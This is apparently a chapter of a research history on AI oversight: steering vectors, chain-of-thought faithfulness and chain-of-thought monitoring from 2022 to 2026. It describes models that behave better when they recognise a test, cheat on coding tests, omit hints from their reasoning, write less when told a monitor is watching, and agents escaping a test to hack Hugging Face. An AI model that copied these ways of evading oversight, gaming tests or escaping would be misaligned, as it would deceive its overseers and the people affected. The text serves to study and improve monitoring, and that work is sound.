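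A failed steering attempt is just as hard to interpret. If a vector has no effect, the model may not represent the concept along a line, or the researchers may have missed the right line. They may also have found a different concept. Wehner and colleagues give the example of a model that intends to deceive. Prompts telling it to be honest may activate only its representation of "the human wants me to be honest", not that of "I will be honest". A vector made from those prompts might then have no effect on the deception.

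### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied steering to a chatbot's character in *Persona Vectors*, a project with Anthropic. Their method starts with a trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as one that tells the chatbot to flatter users and one that tells it to be frank, along with questions that give it a chance to do either. The persona vector is the usual difference between average activations, in this case between replies that show the trait and replies that don't. The main traits were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts.

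Earlier groups had already steered personality traits, but the team also used the vectors in more original ways. They measured how far a model's activations lay along each vector to predict when the trait was about to appear. They also used the vectors to examine training data, because training on examples that lie far along a vector tends to push a model towards the trait.

The team also added the vector during training. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on useful medical conversations that contain a lot of flattery. Normally, training shifts the weights towards flattery because that makes the examples easier to predict. Adding the flattery vector to the activations already makes the examples easier to predict, so training shifts the weights less. The company removes the vector after training and should get a less flattering chatbot. In the experiments, this method preserved general ability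 better than subtracting the vector from a finished model.

This use avoids some of the problems that Tan and colleagues found. A vector that works the wrong way on a third of questions is a poor control for a user who asks one question, but training on thousands of examples and screening a large dataset depend more on its average effect. However, the experiments used small open models and traits that are easy to describe, so they provide weaker evidence about subtle traits in the largest models.

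### Audits and models that recognise a test

Before releasing a model, a laboratory tests whether the model will do something harmful. The results may be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. A model that refuses to sabotage a company in an obviously artificial scenario might behave differently in a real office. Telling the model that the scenario is real is unlikely to help and may make it more suspicious.

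Steering offers another way to check whether a model's good test results depend on its suspicion that it is being watched. Researchers collect texts that look like tests and texts that look like ordinary use, and compute a vector from the difference. They then subtract this vector while the model takes the original test again. If its behaviour gets worse, the good result probably depended partly on that suspicion. Earlier groups had similarly steered models' beliefs about the current year and about the user's age and gender.

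Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. The model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it, says that some harmful behaviour became more common when internal representations connected with recognising an evaluation were suppressed. A leading developer had thus used steering on its own model as part of a decision about release.

The studies of reliability affect how to interpret such a test. If the steered model behaves as well as before, it may be safe, or the vector may have failed to remove the suspicion. Tan and colleagues found that many vectors fail on a large share of inputs, so unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence of safety. If behaviour gets worse, the cause might be general damage from steering, as when a happiness vector made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. Auditors can check for such damage by adding random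 vectors of the same size and by testing whether the model still does its ordinary work competently.

Prompting's higher score in AxBench matters little for auditing. Auditors need to change what a model assumes without giving it another instruction that it might treat as suspicious, and they don't need the most efficient way to change what it writes. They can also try many vectors and inspect the results, whereas a product would need one that works every time.

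### What happened to attention after the negative tests

Attention to activation steering did not collapse after 2024. A collapse would have been good evidence that researchers respond to failed tests. In 2025, Wehner and colleagues described a rapidly growing literature, though many of the papers they reviewed must have been under way before Tan's results could influence them. The new methods, defences and benchmarks still appearing in the summer of 2026, a year and a half after AxBench, are stronger evidence that attention continued.

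Most of the critics kept working on steering. Daniel Tan, who led the 2024 study, co-wrote the survey, as did David Krueger, who had worked on Braun's comparison of seven prompt types. Wu and colleagues published a new steering method in the same paper as their discouraging comparison. The tests had shown where steering was weak, but not that it never worked, and all seven of Braun's prompt types had a positive effect on average. A researcher could therefore reasonably treat the weaknesses as problems to fix.

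Sparse autoencoders come closer to the pattern in which a method fails a test and then loses attention. Jørgensen and Hansen wrote in 2026 that optimism about them had faded, and presented their own paper as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. But AxBench may be only one of several reasons optimism faded, and researchers can become less optimistic about a method without publishing fewer papers on it.

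Steering's limited adoption in products is more consistent with the negative results. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis submitted in June 2025, Braun (2026) names inconsistent effects and poor transfer as reasons why steering had not spread widely in real applications. He argues that the effects are inconsistent because a single added vector is too simple for behaviours that models don't represent along a line.

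The clearest change is in what people use steering for. In 2023, people mainly hoped it would make chatbots truthful or harmless in conversations with users, while using little compute. By late 2025, the best-supported uses were suppressing a topic even when attackers try to elicit it, screening training data, and testing how a model behaves when it no longer suspects a test. For these tasks, prompting is a poor substitute or steering only has to work on average. This suggests that results affected what researchers used steering for more than how much they worked on it.

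However, research results only partly explain the shift. Newer models had started to recognise tests, so laboratories would have wanted a tool to suppress that recognition whatever AxBench had found. Anthropic also had interpretability researchers and full access to its models' activations, while an outside group with the same idea could have tried it only on an open model.

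## Overseeing written reasoning before reasoning models, 2022 to 2024

Probes and steering vectors work on activations, which people can't read directly. In 2022 researchers found that large language models solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning first. This text gave researchers another source of evidence about how a model reaches an answer, and that August Tamera Lanham proposed supervising models by checking it. Few researchers took up the idea until reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

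### Chain-of-thought prompting

Some researchers had already used intermediate steps, known as "scratchpads", to help models with programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google got large models to write such steps without extra training. Their prompt included eight solved problems, with the working as well as the answers. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The working is that two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

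The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples it had seen gave only answers, but when they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

On a set of school maths problems, the method raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version's score fell slightly, from 4.9% to 4.1%, and small models often wrote fluent nonsense. Researchers soon found an even simpler method, which was to add the instruction "Let's think step by step" (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023).

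Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered. Another Google model, LaMDA, solved 6.5% of the problems without reasoning and 14.3% with it. When it wrote a row of dots instead, it solved 6.4%, and when it gave its reasoning after the answer, 6.1%. The gain therefore seemed to come from what the model wrote before answering. Wei and colleagues thought the text might show people where a model had gone wrong, but they were mainly interested in performance and called interpretability "just a side effect".

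### Lanham's proposal

Lanham, an engineer who had moved into safety research, proposed using that side effect for oversight. She wrote the proposal during a project at MATS, the mentoring programme that also supported early work on steering. In her approach, called externalised reasoning oversight, developers would have a model reason in writing and use an automated tool to scan the text before the model acted on it.

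Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay invoices, and the system writes in its reasoning, "The auditor checks only payments above $10,000, so I will split this one into three." The three payments look normal, but a tool that reads the reasoning can detect the plan and stop them.

This works only if the reasoning influences the answer. A system that had already settled on the three payments could write any respectable justification afterwards. People or their tools must also be able to read the text, which they couldn't do if ordinary-looking phrases contained a code. And the text must not leave out anything important, such as the reason for staying under $10,000. Lanham called reasoning that people could trust in this way "authentic", and admitted that her definition was vague. Later papers mostly use "faithful", meaning that the text accurately represents how the model reached its answer.

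Lanham suggested developing tests of authenticity through something like the builder-and-breaker game in the latent knowledge report. She also suggested giving models fewer layers, so that they would reason less internally and depend more on the text. If a model's reasoning was bad, developers could train it to reason acceptably, but she warned that this might teach it to hide the bad reasoning.

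One commenter doubted that the proposal made alignment easier, since a general test of authenticity might amount to solving the latent knowledge problem. Another pointed out that when people have driven species to extinction, they have mostly done so by accident, for example by changing the species' environment, and that an AI system could likewise harm people without mentioning them in its written reasoning. Lanham replied that she was trying to catch only reasoning that people would disapprove of.

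Others worried that a model that has to explain everything might be less competitive than one that doesn't, because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. Lanham wanted her models to be reasonably competitive with ordinary ones, but in 2022 nobody knew whether they would be.

### Planted cues

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. They added irrelevant cues to the prompts, such as making "A" the right answer to every solved example or having the user suggest an answer. The models shifted their answers towards the cue but justified them on other grounds. Turpin and colleagues also found that models justified answers biased against demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

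In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) repeated two of these tests at Anthropic on a model related to its chatbot Claude 1.3. They told the model which answer the user favored, always a wrong one, and that the user was curious to hear its view. Accuracy with chain-of-thought reasoning fell by 21.3 percentage points, and they never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points when the model answered directly after seeing solved examples, so writing out its reasoning did not make it less susceptible to the suggestion.

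The all-"A" cue lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 in Turpin's experiments, which used different questions and an earlier Claude model. Hidden influence therefore varies a lot with the cue and the set-up. But one strong cue is enough to show that a reader can't assume the reasoning is complete.

### Cutting short and corrupting the reasoning

By then Lanham had joined Anthropic. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's reasoning influences its answers when nobody has planted a cue. The tests used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 samples of reasoning per question. The samples averaged four sentences.

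In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, the reasoning probably made no difference. In another test, they added a mistake to one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find the share of the population with at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but left the question unchanged, the model used the wrong figure and calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

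The table shows six of the eight sets. The scores for the two tests are roughly the average share of answers that changed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
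| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions, which the model could usually answer without it. Reasoning also often changed the answer on logic questions, but it hardly improved accuracy there.

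Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the phrasing of the reasoning carried hidden information. They had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, which should have removed any such information, but accuracy stayed about the same. In another test, they replaced the reasoning with dots to see whether the model was using the extra text as time for unwritten calculation. The dots did not improve accuracy. Both results supported Lanham's proposal, at least for models like this one.

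Larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. The same pattern appeared on addition problems, especially easy sums. Lanham and colleagues suggested using a less capable model where faithful reasoning is important, but developers can't do that when they want to oversee their most advanced systems.

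However, the comparison used the same questions for all the models, even though the larger ones were better at answering them. A large model may not rely on its written reasoning for easy arithmetic but still need it for problems that are hard for it. The models also came from a single family. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) tested the pattern on other models and raised the concern that such a measure may partly reflect a model's accuracy.

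None of these tests compared the text with the model's actual reasoning, which nobody could observe. A model may know the answer before it writes and still explain correctly why that answer is right. In other cases, the answer may depend on the text but also on something the model did not write down.

### Splitting questions to improve faithfulness

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to make reasoning more faithful by splitting questions into smaller ones. In one of their examples, the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model splits this into subquestions about when each band formed, gets the answers 1996 and 2004, and concludes that The Shins came first. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate conversation. If a user has suggested that Paramore came first, the conversations about the dates don't include that suggestion.

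They compared this with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and with a version in which the model writes all the subquestions and answers in one text. The test had 1,200 questions from four sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an added mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | Not applicable | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
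| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering the subquestions separately made the model depend much more on its written reasoning and protected it best from the suggestion. The protection was incomplete, perhaps because the original question appears again when the model combines the answers. Keeping the subquestions in one text improved one measure of faithfulness and worsened the other, so averaging the two would hide a serious weakness.

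The most faithful method was also 4.2 points less accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, a problem Ought had also faced when it divided tasks among people. Radhakrishnan and colleagues knew of Ought's work and cite both it and the 2018 amplification paper. Someone from Ought had also commented that Lanham's proposal was similar to Ought's own approach. After interest in amplification had declined, factored cognition thus had a second use in keeping a model's reasoning faithful.

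### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

These experiments led some people to dismiss written reasoning. A 2024 forum post, *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, accepted that the text doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, but disputed that reading it is pointless.

People who monitor a model need its written reasoning to reveal dangerous plans often enough to be useful, which is a lower standard than a complete account of every answer. For example, an accountant's notes may not mention that the accountant chose a supplier because a friend works there. The notes explain that choice poorly, but they are still useful to an auditor if they reveal a plan to move money to a private account. In 2026, Zaman and Srivastava similarly argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers who call reasoning unfaithful because it omits a hint are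 confusing unfaithfulness with incompleteness.

There is also reason to expect complicated plans to appear in the text, because a language model's fixed number of layers limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before it produces the next word. To continue a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Following a user's suggestion takes very little hidden reasoning, but working out how to sabotage a project without getting caught may take a lot. A commenter on *ai cot reasoning is often unfaithful*, a later forum post, therefore argued that experiments with simple hints provide little evidence about the cases that matter most for safety.

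This argument is plausible, but nobody knew exactly how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. The addition experiments suggest that larger models can do more. So while a bad plan in the text is a good reason to intervene, harmless-looking text is much weaker evidence that the model has no such plan.

### Who worked on it

Chain-of-thought prompting quickly became a standard technique, but most research on it was about performance, a point *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) makes about the early papers. A count of papers on chain of thought would therefore greatly exaggerate how many people wanted to use it for oversight.

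Lanham's proposal received 23 comments on LessWrong in 2022, and the post about the two Anthropic papers received 13 in July 2023. The 2023 index of alignment research listed two people under Anthropic's work on externalised reasoning, Lanham and Ansh Radhakrishnan, but didn't estimate how many worked on it. Its estimates for other work were about 15 people full-time on one branch of activation steering and perhaps 80 on the more ambitious kind of interpretability.

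The papers' long author lists make the effort look larger than it was. Lanham's paper lists 30 people, but she did all the experimental work, and most of the others had helped build the models and infrastructure. Everyone listed on either paper worked at Anthropic except Jan Brauner, who was at Oxford. Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, who also studied debate, co-wrote both.

Other researchers did use the tests. For example, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapted three of them to measure faithfulness one question at a time. This work didn't produce a working monitor. The next annual list, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, had an entry on making reasoning faithful "through separation and paraphrasing", but no longer had one for externalised reasoning at Anthropic. It estimated that more than 100 people were working full-time on testing models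 for dangerous capabilities and behaviour.

By the end of 2023, the idea of overseeing written reasoning had a name, a clear proposal, published measurements and the support of a leading laboratory, but it still attracted few people. This suggests that framing or prestige is not enough to draw attention. The measurements may have put people off, though, because they suggested that reasoning would become less faithful as models grew.

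### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, often on problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to reason in ways that led to correct answers. It learns to write at length, check its work and try another approach when the first one fails.

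This training encourages the model to use what it writes and, Korbak and colleagues argue, puts less pressure on it to make its reasoning look good. The 2023 experiments mostly involved about four sentences of reasoning on questions that the model could often answer without any. A reasoning model may write several pages on a problem it can't solve otherwise, so a monitor has more to read, and more of it is likely to affect the answer. On easy questions, the written reasoning can still have little effect on the answer. The interpretability company Goodfire later reported in *Reasoning Theater* that large reasoning models often keep writing after they have internally settled on an answer, especially on easier tasks.

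Reasoning models also largely removed a drawback that commenters had worried about in 2022. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to give up some accuracy to get more faithful reasoning, whereas developers now wanted models to reason in writing because it made them more capable. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, all the most capable models are now trained to do this by default. A safety team could read what its company's best model was already writing, and no longer had to persuade the company to build a special kind of model.

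Interest began to grow soon afterwards. In the discussion of *o1 is a bad idea*, a forum user argued that models like o1 might be safer than the alternatives if their reasoning stayed faithful, and that "way more people should be working" on this. After OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, an Open Philanthropy employee asked on LessWrong whether anyone wanted to do related research, to help the funder judge demand for grants.

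But the same training could also make the text harder to read. A commenter on Lanham's proposal had predicted in 2022 that a model rewarded for correct conclusions would pack more information into each word than people do, until its words lost their ordinary meanings. If that happened, the reasoning could still determine the answer, but people could no longer follow it.

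## Chain-of-thought monitoring, 2025 and 2026

Less than two years after the first reasoning models appeared, OpenAI was using other models to read the reasoning of its most advanced systems during training. Two experiments from the spring of 2025 shaped the discussion that led to this practice. In the first, reading a model's reasoning made it much easier to catch the model cheating. In the second, when a hint changed a model's answer, the model usually didn't mention the hint in its reasoning.

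### Cheating on tests and following hints

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another that was learning to write software. The second model earned rewards when its programs passed automated tests, and it sometimes found ways to pass them without doing the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the commands, edits, test results and finished program may reveal that something is wrong, but not whether the model knew it was exploiting a weakness in the tests. Baker and colleagues compared a monitor that saw only these actions and results with one that also read the model's reasoning.

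One way to cheat was to end the tests early so that the program appeared to pass. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), an explainer for general readers, reports that the monitor caught this trick 60% of the time when it saw only the model's actions and 95% of the time when it also saw the reasoning. Those figures cover a single trick and leave out false alarms, which matter because a monitor that flagged every program would catch every cheat. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also points out that the monitor doesn't have to be as good at programming as the model it watches, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a strong model with a weaker one.

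Anthropic published a less encouraging test in April. Its researchers applied the 2023 method of planted cues to two reasoning models, giving them test questions along with a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to fit the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often made up an argument for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

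The two sets of percentages measure different things. Baker's monitor succeeded if it found any sign of cheating, whereas Anthropic counted a success only when the model acknowledged the hint. Following a hint also takes almost no thought, but to cheat on a software test, a model has to learn how the test works, find a weak point and write an edit that exploits it. Its plan is therefore more likely to appear in the text.

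METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, made a similar distinction that August in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggested thinking of the text more as a tool that helps a model remember and plan than as the model's account of itself. METR's experiments suggested that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

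The 25% figure may also understate how much the reasoning reveals. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures. The invented arguments are harder to defend as faithful, because they would mislead a reader about why the model chose its answer.

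### Why hard tasks may need written reasoning

In a position paper released on 15 July 2025, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons, which they called necessity and propensity, why a model's chain of thought might be revealing.

A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, must write out long chains of reasoning because it has a fixed number of layers. A result at the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as written text. If a model has 100 layers and, as a simplification, can carry out one step of a plan in each, a plan with 1,000 consecutive steps takes at least ten passes through the network, with some text written between them.

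The Transformer design doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, since the model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expected models to keep using words in their usual senses because they first learn from human writing. They used the term "externalised reasoning property" for the claim that, on sufficiently hard tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this chain of thought by default.

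Propensity covers cases where a model could do a task without writing out its reasoning but reveals its intentions anyway. For example, a model that had obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Monitoring that depends on propensity is less secure, because a model can stop revealing its intentions without losing any ability.

Developers could accidentally destroy either advantage. Heavier reinforcement learning might make the reasoning drift away from readable English, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the reasoning is clear. A developer might also reward reasoning for being short or polite. Even if the developer never scored the reasoning, people rating the answers might see it and prefer answers whose reasoning looked pleasant. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026)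 later confirmed that several kinds of training pressure can make reasoning less informative in models whose rewards encouraged cheating. A new architecture might also pass information back to earlier layers as numbers, so that the model would no longer need to write out its reasoning.

The paper reported no experiment of its own, and its claims had very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support in July 2025 |
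|---|---|
| Misbehaving models often state their intentions | Earlier experiments, including Baker's |
| Written reasoning is incomplete | Earlier experiments, including Anthropic's |
| Long chains of steps must pass through the text | The Transformer's design and a theoretical result from 2024 |
| People can usually understand the text | Experience with existing models |
| The most serious harms require long reasoning | The authors' judgement, which they called an open question |
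| More reinforcement learning or new architectures could end monitorability | Older experiments, prototypes and extrapolation |
| Developers should measure monitorability, publish the scores and use them in decisions | A recommendation |

The judgement about serious harms may be the weakest part of the argument. Secretly stealing a model's weights probably takes a long plan, but deleting a hospital's records might take one command. Korbak and colleagues expected more dangers that need little planning as people trust AI systems with more important work. They also warned that a model could look harmless because it did its harmful reasoning in its activations, and that monitoring could create a false sense of safety.

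Their recommendations were also cautious. They suggested that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, but might also reasonably accept a small fall in exchange for a much better aligned model. They took no position on whether companies should show the reasoning to users, because doing so might pressure companies to train it to look safe.

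### Authors from rival laboratories

The paper had 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, so more than half came from three competing companies. Another six were at the UK AI Security Institute, and the rest came from Meta, Amazon, universities, start-ups and nonprofits. The four endorsers were Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and John Schulman of Thinking Machines. The authors signed as individuals and did not commit their organisations to anything.

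Many of these researchers had already worked on the other three agendas. Geoffrey Irving, Beth Barnes and Julian Michael had worked on debate, and Buck Shlegeris had co-written the 2018 amplification paper. Victoria Krakovna had contributed to a winning entry in the latent knowledge contest, Scott Emmons had questioned contrast-consistent search, and Dan Hendrycks had co-written *Representation Engineering*. Part of the rise in interest in monitoring came from established alignment researchers moving to a new topic.

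Press coverage relied heavily on these names. Crouse (2025), in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, named the laboratories and all four endorsers before explaining what a chain of thought is. Eight months later, a post on X revived interest in the paper by announcing that 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had issued a joint warning. NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* (2026) then described the paper as a study finding that models may be hiding their thoughts, although that was closer to Anthropic's result. Prestige therefore accounted for much of the paper's attention among general readers, and even made its recommendations look like research findings.

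It is a weaker explanation for the laboratories' interest. Anthropic was named on the 2023 faithfulness papers, but few researchers followed its lead. Since then, reasoning models had given monitors much more text to check. OpenAI also had Baker's results from its own systems, and Baker was one of the position paper's three senior authors. The effects of good results and good timing are hard to separate, because nobody could have run Baker's comparison on a reasoning model in 2022. But Anthropic published a discouraging result between Baker's study and the position paper, and it did not slow the rise in attention, so attention did not depend only on the balance of good and bad results.

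The change of vocabulary from "faithfulness" to "monitorability" probably made it easier to accommodate both findings, because monitorability is a less demanding standard. Researchers had earlier tested whether reasoning was faithful and usually found that it was not completely faithful.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI took up the paper's first recommendation in December with *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Their designs cover both of the spring experiments. In some evaluations, researchers change the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. In others, the monitor has to predict whether a program cheats. A third type uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of several theorems, and the monitor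 has to identify which one the model used.

OpenAI's score, called g-mean², multiplies the share the monitor flags among cases with the property by the share it clears among cases without it. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating programs and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. False alarms lower the score, so a monitor that flags every program scores zero even though it catches all the cheating.

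Most of the models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. One exception was a test of whether models disclose sycophancy, where scores were very low. During two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. This eased a concern raised in the position paper, but OpenAI acknowledged that two runs could not rule out problems at larger scales.

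The effect of model size was more worrying. OpenAI trained a series of models of increasing size and found that, at equal levels of ability, a large model that reasoned briefly was harder to monitor than a small one that reasoned at length. A company could therefore use the smaller model to get a similar result with reasoning that is easier to monitor, but it would have to pay for more computation. OpenAI called this extra cost a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them didn't fit the trend.

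Researchers also got more information by asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and letting the monitor read the new reasoning. This improved detection, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question. The models were more candid in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Other groups could then measure their own models in the same way. The hope in the position paper was that this would lead to a common standard.

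### Norms, graders and daily use

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI companies set up to work on safety, proposed several of the paper's suggestions as norms. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommended that developers publish monitorability scores, avoid training reasoning to "look nice", and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps. The advice on architecture went further than that of Korbak and colleagues, who had only suggested that developers consider the question and record their decision. But the Forum qualified its advice on training and architecture with "all else equal", so a company could still choose a faster or more capable design.

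OpenAI tries to follow the second norm by hiding models' reasoning from automated graders. The graders score a model's output during reinforcement learning, and if they also saw its reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well. Despite this precaution, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

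In March 2026 OpenAI also began to report controllability in its system cards. Controllability is how often a model can change its reasoning when told to. In one test a model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. High scores are worrying because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may be able to disguise it. OpenAI titled its announcement *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. An earlier model, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

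Daily use of chain-of-thought monitoring grew quickly after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. By the autumn, OpenAI was monitoring all its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and its staff's use of its programming agent, Codex. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system in which probes check a model's activations for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can examine the full record before a person decides what to do.

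When OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through this system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. A replay is an easier test than a new attack, because the engineers knew what had happened. In September, however, the system took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how much the reasoning contributed, since the monitors also used activations and actions.

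The incident was a stronger reason for this expansion than any paper. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that OpenAI paused some development in August, partly to make sure it could monitor its models. There is less public evidence about other companies. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) mention a plan that Google DeepMind published in June for monitoring its internal agents, but they argue that most businesses lack the tools to monitor agents at all. Recording every step is expensive, the records are spread across several companies, and someone still has to review the alerts.

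### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote.

Controllability rose sharply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its own reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.3% from March, which came from longer reasoning, where control is harder. But all three models were given the same test, so the limitation that OpenAI had called reassuring in the spring had largely disappeared by the autumn, at least for reasoning of this length.

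When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only commands and no written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this in 2025, because a monitor can't detect a plan that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

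OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra could both behave better and be harder to check. But if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, part of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less of its misbehaviour in that reasoning.

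The company kept using the method. It called preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools outside the company, and accepted that this would take significant computing power. It also wrote that auditors need techniques that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning. The position paper had advised measuring monitorability, publishing the scores, and letting them influence decisions. The company followed the last part of this advice less clearly than the rest, since the lower score led to more safeguards but Astra still went on sale.

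### The dispute over looping

Part of the decline probably comes from Astra's design. In an ordinary Transformer, information passes through each layer once before the model writes the next token. Astra has recurrent depth, so information from a later layer returns to an earlier one and passes through some layers again. In the simplified model with 100 layers, going through all of them twice allows 200 steps per token. The 1,000-step plan then takes five tokens instead of ten, so the model can write less along the way.

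Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra had 8.6 times the odds of solving a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning as the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved half of such tasks, Astra would solve about 90%. Looping may not explain all of the difference, since more capable models generally need to write less.

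Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the number of consecutive steps in Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several critics accepted that Astra itself might not be the main problem, but told Fortune (2026) that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of these critics, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead the industry toward a standard. Both men had signed the 2025 paper, which named new architectures as a threat.

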